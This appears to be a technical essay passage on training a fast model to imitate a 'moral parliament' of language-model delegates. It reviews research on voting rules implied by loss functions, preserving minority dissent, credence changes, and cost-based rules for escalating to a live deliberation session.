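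Ecoffet and Lehman had to write each moral theory by hand as a numerical reward. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) introduced AMULED, a system that replaces the handwritten rewards with a language model's judgments.

1. A policy learns its main task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.
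2. The software describes the current situation in words and asks GPT-4o-mini what to do, once for each of five outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. Each answer gives a probability to every available action.
3. The software fuses the five sets of probabilities into one.
4. A copy of the policy trains further with a new reward:

reward = fused probability of the action − λ × (distance from the original policy)

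λ controls how strongly the penalty discourages the copy from forgetting its main task. After training, the policy runs without the language model. In one of the two test tasks, it takes just eight numbers as input and outputs a move.

The fusion method comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors, some of which may be faulty. It gives an outlook more weight the closer its probabilities are to those of the others, then adjusts the weights to somewhat favor outlooks that spread their probabilities more evenly. Finally, the software uses Dempster's rule to combine the weighted average with itself four times. When every probability belongs to a single action, as it does here, this is the same as raising each action's average to the fifth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

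Suppose four outlooks give action A 70% and action B 30%, and the fifth gives them 30% and 70%. With equal weights, A would average 62%. Under the fusion method, the dissenting outlook's weight falls from a fifth to a seventeenth, which raises A's average to 68%. Raising the averages to the fifth power then turns A's 68% into 98%. So the policy learns from a reward that makes the disagreement look like near-unanimity.

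AMULED gives more weight to moral theories that agree with one another, whereas a moral parliament takes its weights from the developer's credences. Weighting by agreement makes sense for thermometers, because a reading that differs from the rest is probably wrong. It is much harder to justify for moral theories, because being outnumbered is not evidence that a theory is mistaken. Under AMULED, three theories that share an error would increase one another's weight.

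Dubey and colleagues tested the system in two small simulated worlds. In the first, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk in a room with five crying babies and six sleeping ones. It should take a short route that comforts the crying babies and avoids waking the others. In the second, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions and stay in its lane, but it should also rescue elderly women trapped in the traffic, which it does by driving through their positions.

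| Training | Fetching milk | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | Short routes, babies ignored | Few collisions, no deliberate rescues |
| Handwritten reward | Best overall | Most rescues, but many collisions and lane changes |
| Simulated human feedback | Worse than AMULED | About 10 rescues and 4 collisions |
| AMULED | Close to perfect with the babies, but not always on an ideal route | More rescues than with simulated human feedback, and a better balance between goals |

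The driving result is encouraging, but the comparisons are weak. The "human" feedback came from rule-following programs, not people. The handwritten reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane, so the car predictably swerved a lot, and a designer could have tried other numbers.

The tasks also involve little moral uncertainty. In the milk task, the prompt gave every outlook the ethical goals by including an instruction to consider whether each move would disturb a sleeping baby or comfort a crying one. Some of the errors had nothing to do with ethics. GPT-4o-mini's responses sometimes noted that a sleeping baby lay to the right and that waking it was wrong, but the model went right anyway because the milk was in that direction, even when going up would have brought it just as close.

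The delegates may not represent their moral theories accurately. The consequentialist version of the car favoured staying in its lane and rescued fewer people than the others, which is odd for a theory that judges actions by their results. Its prompt covered both utilitarianism and ethical egoism (the view that one should pursue one's own interests), so it is unclear which theory its choices reflect. A developer should check what each delegate recommends on its own before training a model on their combined verdicts.

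Dubey and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the outlooks, including a majority vote and a simple average. Their method did best on most of the ethical goals, but others did better on lane changes. In every version, each outlook's probabilities were produced independently of the others', so there was no debate and no way to offer a compromise.

### Training on negotiations

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on negotiations. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, took one of 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as keeping costs down and maximising quality, and discussed one of 1,100 dilemmas for up to seven turns. Another model decided whether they had reached a concrete agreement. If they had, it scored the outcome from 0 to 5 against a written description of "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence,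 power and vitality. If they hadn't, the score was zero.

The trained model became substantially better at resolving conflicts without losing general language ability. On the written goal, it did about as well as a model trained without negotiation.

This is the closest published work to distilling a negotiation, but its roles are practical attitudes instead of the moral theories used in a moral parliament, and they have no credences or votes. The written description sets the standard for a good agreement, as in constitution-based training. The reward applies to the dialogue instead of the final answer, so the model mainly learns how to negotiate. That could produce better delegates for live sessions, but it doesn't teach a student to predict the outcome without a session.

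Scoring a failure to agree as zero is risky in a moral parliament. A Kantian delegate that refuses to endorse a lie would get nothing, while one that gives in would get the agreement's score. After enough training, the delegates might agree easily because they no longer hold to their theories.

### Debates with known answers

Work on distilling debates is most advanced for questions with correct answers. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a large model debate problems in mathematics and medicine, then trained smaller models on the transcripts. They compared three methods. In the simplest, the smaller model learns to reproduce a successful debater's reasoning and answer. In the next, it learns from up to three correct solutions to each problem, chosen for their different approaches. The most elaborate method trains a separate model to score individual reasoning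 steps and uses those scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

On average, training improved the students' performance by 4.8%, leaving them only slightly behind the live debate. The average gain was 4–6% on tasks like those in the training data and 1–3% on unfamiliar ones. The step-scoring method was the most reliable, while the other two improved performance in some experiments and reduced it in others. Luo and colleagues ran 120 experiments but didn't repeat them to measure random variation, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

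Adding debaters didn't always help. Going from five debaters to 10 or 20 gave modest gains for a student model with eight billion parameters. It gave no gains for one with 0.6 billion and sometimes lowered its accuracy, probably because the small model couldn't absorb longer and more varied arguments. Adding transcripts didn't reliably help either. This suggests that a developer training a small student on a parliament's debates should spend money on checking the sessions before adding delegates.

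Training an eight-billion-parameter student took about six hours on one processor with the simplest method and 20 hours on eight processors with step scoring. At an illustrative $3 per processor-hour, these runs would cost about $18 and $480. The $500 training cost used in the earlier break-even calculation is therefore realistic even for the most expensive method.

Unlike a parliament, Luo and colleagues always knew the right answer. They used another model to compare each debater's final answer with the known solution, and kept only the reasoning that led to that solution as training data. This filter removes debates in which a confident debater talked the others into a mistake, a problem that was common in earlier experiments.

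Moral questions don't come with such an answer. If a developer treated the parliament's verdict as the right one, the filter would select only the winning side's arguments, so after a 60–40 vote the student would never see the losing side's case. The step-scoring method would go further, because it rewards steps that match the debaters' consensus and uses steps from debaters who disagree as bad examples. If a Kantian disagreed with the consensus, even a sound objection would count as an error in reasoning.

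The earlier checks for invented facts, one-sided deals and unstable verdicts don't need a known correct answer. They catch bad procedure, but they can't catch a wrong verdict that is stable and well argued.

### Verdicts alone or verdicts with reasons

The simplest training example is a case and its verdict. A fuller one also includes the delegates' arguments. These seem likely to help, since a student trained on the parliament's reasons for protecting the photographs should do better with a folder of love letters. Luo and colleagues argue this, and their results in mathematics support it, but their results in medicine mostly don't.

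The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each student was trained and tested on the same subject. "Answers only" means training on the known correct answers. "Reasoning" means the step-scoring method, with debates by Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Student | Maths: untrained | Maths: answers only | Maths: reasoning | Medicine: untrained | Medicine: answers only | Medicine: reasoning |
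|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 89.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

In mathematics, training on answers alone made four of the five students worse, while training on reasoning improved all five. In medicine, training on answers alone improved every student. It worked much better than training on reasoning for three students and about equally well for the other two.

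This is probably because the school mathematics problems take several steps, and a student that learns to write the answer immediately can't work through them. The medical questions are multiple choice and depend more on knowledge, so a student can do fairly well by matching questions to answers. Moral verdicts probably involve both kinds of problem. Recognising that a folder is private and that its owner can still be reached is like the medical questions, while working out which compromise three theories would accept is more like the mathematics.

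So a fast model may need only verdicts to handle ordinary cases, if it has been trained on many similar cases. Reasons should matter more for unusual combinations of facts, but the full design sends many of those to a live session anyway.

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) trained a model on both moral decisions and the reasons for them. It added utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for reaching the decision that its assigned theory recommends and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On scenarios unlike those in training, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. This is good evidence that a model can learn to apply a moral theory to new cases. Because decisions and reasons were rewarded together, the gains don't show how much the reasons contributed. Each theory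 also had its own target, so the model never had to combine them.

Rewarding the quality of moral arguments can teach a model to sound sure of itself without improving its judgment, and this failure is hard to notice. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained became more decisive but judged no better. It also used "must" and "should" far more, and "because" and "though" less. On everyday advice questions, the share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Most of these changes were similar whichever moral theory the prompt assigned. The model did not become a better Kantian when it argued as one, and its use of Kantian terms fell from 21.9 to 18.9 per 1,000 words.

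That model was judging its own arguments, not imitating recorded ones, but a student trained on a parliament's speeches could pick up similar habits. Delegates speak to persuade, and in Zohny's debates their speeches contained invented figures. It would be safer to train on a neutral summary of the facts that mattered, each theory's main objection, and what each side gave up in the deal.

Reasons also take time to write, often more than driving or conversation allows. The developer can train the student to write its verdict before its reasons, then stop it after the verdict when time is short. Training on the reasons might still improve the student, but writing them can't help it decide a particular case, because it has already given its verdict.

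The order may also change the verdict, as it often did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's forum study. A student that reasons first may therefore disagree on many cases with one that answers immediately, even if both learned from the same sessions. The developer should test the student in the format the agent will use.

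## How the training target changes the voting rule and the minority's share

A student can fit its training data perfectly and still choose an option the parliament would have rejected. Fitting one model to several delegates' answers combines them under some voting rule, even if the developer never picked one. The rule depends on the labels and on the loss, the formula that measures how far the student's output is from each label.

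### One parliament, three winners

The 100 delegates from the earlier example rank three options: 40 rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them C, B, A; and 25 rank them B, C, A. This time, they also score each option from 0 to 1.

| Delegates | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

A developer could train three different students on these delegates.

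| Labels | Loss | What the student learns about A, B and C | Rule, if it takes the top option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each delegate's vote | Cross-entropy | Vote shares of 40%, 25% and 35% | Plurality (most first choices) | A |
| Each delegate's choice between two options | Bradley–Terry | Scores in the order of the Borda points: 80, 125 and 95 | Borda count | B |
| Each delegate's scores | Squared error | Mean scores of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.575 | Expected choiceworthiness | C |

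Each student fits its labels as well as possible, but the students choose three different options. Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem that reasonable voting rules agree doesn't apply here, because the differences between these delegates aren't merely due to chance.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the recorded vote. If a share *p* of the delegates vote for A and the student gives A a probability of *q*, the average loss is

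−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. So the student learns the vote shares even if each training example contains only one delegate's vote, provided the examples include delegates in proportion to their seats. The developer then has to decide how to use the shares. Always taking the largest gives plurality voting. Drawing an option at random according to the shares gives proportional chances voting, with the real lottery that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

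Under squared error, the best single score *s* for A minimises 0.40(s − 1)² + 0.60(s − 0)², which gives s = 0.40. In general, the best score is the credence-weighted mean of the delegates' scores. This is expected choiceworthiness with every theory on the same scale, so a developer who chose a parliament to avoid comparing theories' units reintroduces that comparison by using this loss. The mean is also open to fanaticism if the scores have no limits. A theory with 1% credence that scores an option at −1,000 lowers the option's mean score by 10. Absolute error would give the median instead. Such a theory can hardly move the median, but the median also ignores how strongly a larger minority objects.

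### Why pooled comparisons give a Borda count

Developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score *r* and predicts

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what this model learns from people who disagree. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. In a parliament's pooled comparisons, the hidden context is which delegate answered. The paper proves that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which here is equivalent to each option's average share of wins against the others. B wins 62.5% of its comparisons, C wins 47.5% and A wins 40%, so the scores rank them in that order.

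Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, no small change to an option's score can reduce the loss, so the student's predicted win rate for the option, averaged over its opponents, must equal the real one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an option with a higher real win rate must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, that data is unlimited and that the model can give each option any score. A parliament's records are unlikely to meet the first condition, because delegates mostly compare the proposals that attract support. Delegates also reword each other's proposals, which can change the winner. Suppose 60 delegates prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds B′, a rewording of B that everybody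 considers slightly worse. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and B′ gets 40, so B wins. The developer should therefore merge near-copies before training. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, though it depends on how the developer measures closeness.

The Borda count has some appeal for a parliament because it favours options that most delegates find acceptable, but it can overrule both the majority and the average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option *b* is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values option *c* at 2. Option *a* has the highest average and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but *b* has a higher Borda count because it beats *c* by 90% to 10%.

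Comparisons also leave out how much each delegate cares. If half the delegates rate B three points above A and the other half rate it one point below, B is better on average. If half rate B one point above A and the other half rate it three points below, B is worse on average. The comparisons split 50–50 in both cases, so no training method can distinguish them from comparisons alone.

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, the student instead ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, *a* would win. Halpern and colleagues note that many AI developers reduce their data to majority labels, treating the disagreement as noise.

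### Votes before and after bargaining

A session can produce two sets of votes. In the photographs case, the delegates first voted 60–40 against deleting the folder, then gave all 100 votes to a proposal to archive it. A student trained on the first votes would copy an opinion poll of the delegates and leave the folder alone. Only a student trained on the final votes would archive it, as the parliament did.

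The final votes make a difficult compromise look like an easy case, though. The delegates vote 100 to 0 for the archive, as they would for renaming a file.

Trades across cases can also make the student's predictions wrong. Suppose T1 has 60 seats and T2 has 40, and T1's delegates agree to vote for T2's option *b* in half of the X cases in return for concessions elsewhere. Option *b* then gets 100% of the vote in those cases and 40% in the other X cases. If the case descriptions don't mention the trades, the student learns to predict 70% for every X case, which matches neither result. The trade is hidden context, like a delegate's identity. The developer can avoid this problem by adding the terms of the deal to the student's input or by fixing one set of weights for the whole policy.

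Saving both the initial and final votes adds almost no overhead. The developer can then train the student on the final votes to choose an action, and train a separate output to predict how divided the delegates were at first.

### What a minority gets

A 51–49 vote and a unanimous one give the same verdict label, so cross-entropy trains the student toward complete confidence in both cases. Any uncertainty the student does learn from verdicts reflects how much the verdict varies between sessions. Suppose one case splits 51–49 for A in every session. In another, every session is unanimous, but changes in wording lead half the sessions to choose A and half to choose B. The student gives A 100% in the first case and 50% in the second, so it is more confident in the case that divides the delegates.

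Vote shares preserve the split, but the minority benefits only if the developer uses them to choose between options. Suppose two theories divide 60–40 on 1,000 unrelated cases with no possible compromise. A student that always takes the top option never sides with the minority, whether it learned from verdicts or from vote shares. A student that picks options at random in proportion to their vote shares sides with the minority about 400 times, but it may occasionally choose a disastrous option.

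Reinforcement learning can shrink the minority's share without anyone intending it. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, and Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(k × reward)

The exponent *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split gives the two options a reward gap of log 1.5. If the starting policy picks each option half the time, the trained policy favours the majority's option by odds of 1.5 to the power *k*. This reproduces the 60–40 split when *k* = 1, but gives 88–12 when *k* = 5 and 98–2 when *k* = 10. The strength of the penalty, though a technical setting, therefore determines how often the policy picks the minority's option.

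In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the usual method with maximal lotteries. This rule picks an option at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat on average in head-to-head votes. Nash learning approximates the rule by training a policy against copies of itself. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each option gets a third, so the student doesn't have to break the cycle arbitrarily. But if one option beats all the others, it gets 100%, even when the vote is 51–49, so the rule does little for minorities.

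*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) comes closer to what a moral parliament is meant to do. It uses pooled comparisons to estimate how large each group could be, then trains a policy to make choices in proportion to those estimates. An adjustable setting shifts the policy toward the head-to-head winner. A parliament's developer can skip the estimation because the credences are already known.

Another way to judge a training method is by how much average benefit it can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person compares options according to a Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β for how consistently they choose. If each person makes one comparison, every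 method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 2.5. So for some populations, any method gets at most about 40% of the possible average utility. Nash learning essentially matches the minimum distortion. Standard preference training has roughly twice the distortion or more when β is large, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy can make its distortion grow exponentially.

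These limits are less worrying for a parliament, because its developer can ask each delegate for scores instead of a single comparison. Average utility is also a questionable standard for a parliament, because calculating it again requires comparing units across theories.

### When the student overrules everyone

At a minimum, if every delegate prefers one option to another, the student should score that option higher. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality, and the Borda count satisfies it. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a student that scores options by a weighted sum of features and learns from pooled comparisons can violate this requirement. The proof covers Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar losses. Such students can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when some set of weights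 would reproduce it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each written principle as a voter, which is very close to a parliament of moral theories. It explains the failure with an example that needs only one voter, a delegate who gives privacy a weight of 1 and free storage space a weight of 0.1, and who compares three options.

| Option | Space | Privacy | Delegate's score |
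|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The delegate prefers *z* to *y*. If the overall size of the student's weights is limited, the student puts almost all of its weight on space, because *x* differs greatly from the other options and getting those comparisons right reduces the loss most. It then scores *z* at about −0.01, below *y*. With several delegates, disagreements have the same effect without an imposed limit, because a large score gap on a disputed pair adds a lot to the loss whichever option the student scores higher.

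Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also showed that weighted sums respect unanimity in an idealised case, where the compared options differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. This suggests that a developer can reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more evenly.

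These proofs show that violations are possible but do not show that they are common. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a training algorithm that produces fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry model on both artificial and real preference data. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, but it needs more information than the majority's choice on each pair. They proved that no weighted-sum rule can guarantee unanimity using only those choices.

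A simpler solution is to train the student on the delegates' scores. If each delegate's scores are a weighted sum of the features, training with squared error gives the student the average of the delegates' weights, which can't reverse a preference that all the delegates share. For other kinds of student, the developer can list every pair on which the delegates agree and check the student's answers.

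A parliament can violate unanimity before training if it adjusts credences to the circumstances separately for each action. Szabo and Modgil show this with a firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. The robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its results, has 60% credence and scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and calculates results elsewhere, has 40% credence and scores them 4 and 3, so both theories prefer the left room.

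The robot's computer is too weak to predict results reliably, so the robot multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on predictions, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on predictions, so the credences remain 60% and 40%. For the right room, the two-level theory uses a simple rule about saving lives instead of predictions, so its credence rises from 40% to 87%.

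| Room | Act utilitarianism | Two-level theory | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (insulin) | 0.60 × 1 | 0.40 × 4 | 2.20 |
| Right (patient) | 0.13 × 0 | 0.87 × 3 | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer left. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They don't think it is a defect, because the robot has good reason to trust some evaluations less than others.

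I think a developer should still avoid adjusting the seats separately for each option. A student trained on the resulting totals would sometimes act against every theory in the parliament, and nobody could justify the action by citing a theory that recommends it. Adjusting the seats once per case, with the same seats for every option, still takes the circumstances into account, and a weighted mean then always respects unanimity. If a prediction is unreliable, the delegate can allow for that in its score.

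### Ways to preserve dissent

The easiest remedy is to train on vote shares instead of verdicts, because the sessions already produce them and the same cross-entropy loss works. But a vote share doesn't show who dissented, or whether the delegates disagreed with one another or were each unsure.

If the data contains only pooled comparisons, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can recover some of the disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range did so 13.4% of the time, and was almost as accurate at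 recognising helpful answers (66.2% against 68.2%).

That is a good safeguard against harmful answers, but it would give small minorities a lot of power in a parliament. A theory with 2% credence could block any option by giving it a terrible score.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also works without knowing who gave which answer. It fits a small set of scoring functions so that the share of functions that score one option above another matches the share of people who prefer that option. Halving the average error requires at most about twice as many functions.

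A parliament's records show which delegate gave which answer, so the developer can score options separately for each theory and take the vote at run time. A single student can do this with a separate small final layer, called a head, for each delegate. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used this design for subjective labelling tasks, with one head per human annotator. Predicting each person's label and then taking the majority worked better than training on the majority label, even for predicting the majority label. With many annotators, separate heads take a lot of computation, so *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to agree and models each group. A parliament with five theories needs only five heads. If the shared part of the student produces 4,000 numbers, five heads that each output one score add about 20,000 weights to a model that may have billions.

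The heads may need a common starting point in training. *Hydra* (2020) first trained a single head on the average of several models' predictions, then copied it and trained each copy to match one model. Without this start, training sometimes failed to converge. A student that answers in words is harder to divide into heads. The developer could instead put the theory's name in the prompt and run the student once per theory, which uses five times as many tokens but adds little delay if the runs happen at the same time.

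*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) offers a way to separate disagreement from noise. The teacher was an ensemble of 100 neural networks trained on the same image-recognition task from different random starting points. Ordinary distillation trains a student on the average of the networks' predictions, but Malinin and colleagues trained their student to predict how the networks' predictions were spread around that average.

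Suppose a parliament's average vote is 50–50 on deleting a folder. Every delegate may be undecided and change its answer from session to session, or half the delegates may always want deletion and the other half never. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, distinguishes the two cases.

| Case | Entropy of the average vote | Average entropy of each delegate | Difference (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
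| Every delegate undecided | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two opposed camps | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A student that predicts the spread can distinguish these cases, unlike one that predicts only the average. The predicted dissent could also help determine when to escalate.

The student that learned the spread was modestly less accurate than an ordinary student on the simplest set of images and slightly more accurate on two others. On the simplest set, which has ten classes, the error rate was 8.0% for a single network, 6.2% for the ensemble, 6.7% for the ordinary student and 7.3% for the one that learned the spread. However, in a test on artificial data, the student that learned the spread predicted little disagreement for some inputs far from its training data, where the ensemble disagreed strongly. Training on extra examples from those regions fixed this, so a parliament's developer would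 need to hold sessions on unusual cases too.

Malinin and colleagues describe the spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to assign probabilities to probabilities. It can represent two camps that are each completely certain, but not two that lean 80–20 in opposite directions. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the approach to continuous outputs, so it would suit delegates' scores.

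The analogy with an ensemble is also imperfect. Malinin and colleagues treat disagreement among their networks as a sign that the networks lack knowledge about an input. A Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about a case they both understand completely, and more data won't resolve that disagreement.

Separate heads are the better choice for a small parliament. If each head predicts how often its delegate would choose each option, the developer can calculate the same three entropies and also see who dissented. The repeat sessions that check a sample of verdicts would also show how often each delegate changes its answer. Predicting the spread makes more sense for a panel too large to give each member a head.

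### Changing the credences after training

Developers may change their minds about moral theories, and the training target determines whether they then need a new student.

| What the student learned | Can the developer change the credences without retraining? |
|---|---|
| Verdicts or vote shares | No, because they already combine the delegates |
| The spread of the delegates' answers | No, because it doesn't show which delegate gave which answer |
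| Each delegate's vote before bargaining | Yes, by recounting the votes |
| Each delegate's vote after bargaining | Not reliably, because different seats can lead to different deals |
| Each delegate's scores | Yes, including a check on whether a known compromise still holds |
| Decisions at many different credences, with the credences as an input | Yes, within the range it trained on |

Ecoffet and Lehman's networks took credences as an input. Distilling a parliament of language models this way would require running sessions at several credence settings. For 20,000 cases, five settings each would cost $5,000, compared with $1,000 for one.

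Scores take fewer resources and can reproduce part of the bargaining. In the photographs case, the Kantian scores deletion at 0.1, leaving the folder alone at 0.9 and the archive at 0.7. Suppose the developer raises the Kantian's seats from 35 to 60 and gives the utilitarian and the virtue ethicist 20 each. Without a deal, deletion now has a 20% chance and leaving the folder alone has 80%, so the Kantian can expect 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. This is more than the archive's 0.7, so the Kantian refuses the compromise. By the same calculation, the Kantian accepts the archive only if the utilitarian has more than 25 seats. A student with one score per delegate can do this calculation for each new case without a new session.

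The developer may also want to change the voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model which predicts the share of people preferring each option in a pair can support either a Borda count or majority voting, with no further training. It can't support plurality voting, because the pairwise shares don't determine how many delegates rank each option first. If one delegate ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if they rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but the first choices are different.

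Adding a theory takes more work than changing credences but doesn't require starting over. The developer has the new delegate score the options already on file and trains one more head on those scores. At about 0.1 cents per case, scoring 20,000 cases would cost $20. But those options came from sessions without the new delegate, so the developer should rerun some sessions with it included to see what it would propose.

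## Deciding when to convene the live parliament

Predicted dissent helps identify difficult cases, but a live session on a difficult case is worthwhile only if it is likely to change what the agent does. The improvement must also outweigh the resources the session uses and the harm of waiting for it.

### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the chance that the fast model is about to make a mistake that a session would correct. Let *L* be the loss from that mistake, *s* the cost of the session and *d* the harm done by the delay. The session averts an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so the agent should escalate when

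p × L > s + d

In the three cases below, a session costs $0.05 and *p* is 0.02.

| Decision | Stakes (L) | Delay harm (d) | Expected loss averted | Session cost plus delay harm | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a shared folder | $1 | $0 | $0.02 | $0.05 | Act |
| Freeze a customer's account | $1,000 | $0 | $20 | $0.05 | Escalate |
| Cut off a tenant's water to stop a flood | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20 | $5,000.05 | Act without waiting |

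When waiting is harmless, the break-even stakes are $2.50. In the flood, waiting does more damage than the mistake could, so the agent shouldn't wait even if the fast model is certain to be wrong.

A session can also replace a good answer with a bad one. If it corrects the fast model's answer in 5% of cases and worsens it in 3%, with similar losses either way, *p* is only 2%. If sessions worsen answers more often than they correct them, *p* is negative and convening one isn't justified, however high the stakes.

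The rule can also go wrong when an agent applies it to one small action at a time. Suppose an agent plans 200 deletions with stakes of $1 each, and they all raise the same question, so the fast model is right about all of them or wrong about all of them. No single deletion justifies a session, but together they have an expected loss of $4, eighty times the price of the one session that would settle them. The software should therefore group repeated actions before it applies the rule. If the repeats are spread over months, the agent can act on the first one immediately and the developer can hold the session that night.

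### Chow's rule and the value of computation

Chow's rule (1970) is a statistical version of this rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the classifier should decline when its highest probability is no more than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether that probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

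*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost, *c*, that varies by case, as a parliament needs. If sessions always give the right answer, *c* is (*s* + *d*) / *L*. For the shared folder, *c* is 0.05, so a fast model that is 98% sure can answer. For the frozen account, *c* is 0.00005, so the model must be more than 99.995% sure. In the flood, *c* is about 5, so the model should always answer.

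No one can measure a model's confidence to a few thousandths of a percent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A classifier that permits or blocks actions could use a higher confidence threshold for permitting than for blocking. For the highest stakes, it is simpler to ignore confidence and escalate whenever there is time.

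Russell and Wefald's theory of rational metareasoning, from 1991, covers any kind of further thinking. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives their value of computation, which for a session amounts to

value = expected value of the best option after the session − value of the best option now − cost

Suppose the fast model values archiving the former employee's photographs at 0.70 and leaving them alone at 0.60. A parliament session has a 30% chance of lowering the value of archiving to 0.35 and a 70% chance of raising it to 0.85. If the value fell, the agent would leave the photographs alone instead. The expected value after the session is therefore 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.775, a gain of 0.075 before subtracting the resources the session uses. If the session could never lower the value of archiving below 0.62, the agent would archive the photographs regardless,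 and the session would be worth nothing. For the same reason, a 60–40 dispute that the parliament has settled the same way a hundred times doesn't need another session.

The formula compares only the options already listed, but delegates can invent new ones. It therefore undervalues a session when every listed option is terrible according to at least one theory, which is when a compromise would help most.

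Estimating whether more deliberation is worthwhile also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that perfect metareasoning would often use more computation than it saves, although a small amount can be better than none. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* credits Russell and Wefald with a method for doing parts of the calculation in advance. A parliament's developer can do something similar by training a small model on past sessions to predict whether a new session would overturn the fast model's answer.

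The harm of delay is easier to learn than the moral benefit of convening the parliament. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) measures this harm by multiplying the time a way of reasoning takes by the value of that time, and it treats both the time and the payoff as known once the reasoning is finished. After a session of the parliament, the developer knows how long it took and whether it changed the decision, but nothing that happens later proves that the new decision was morally better.

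### Confidence, novelty and dissent

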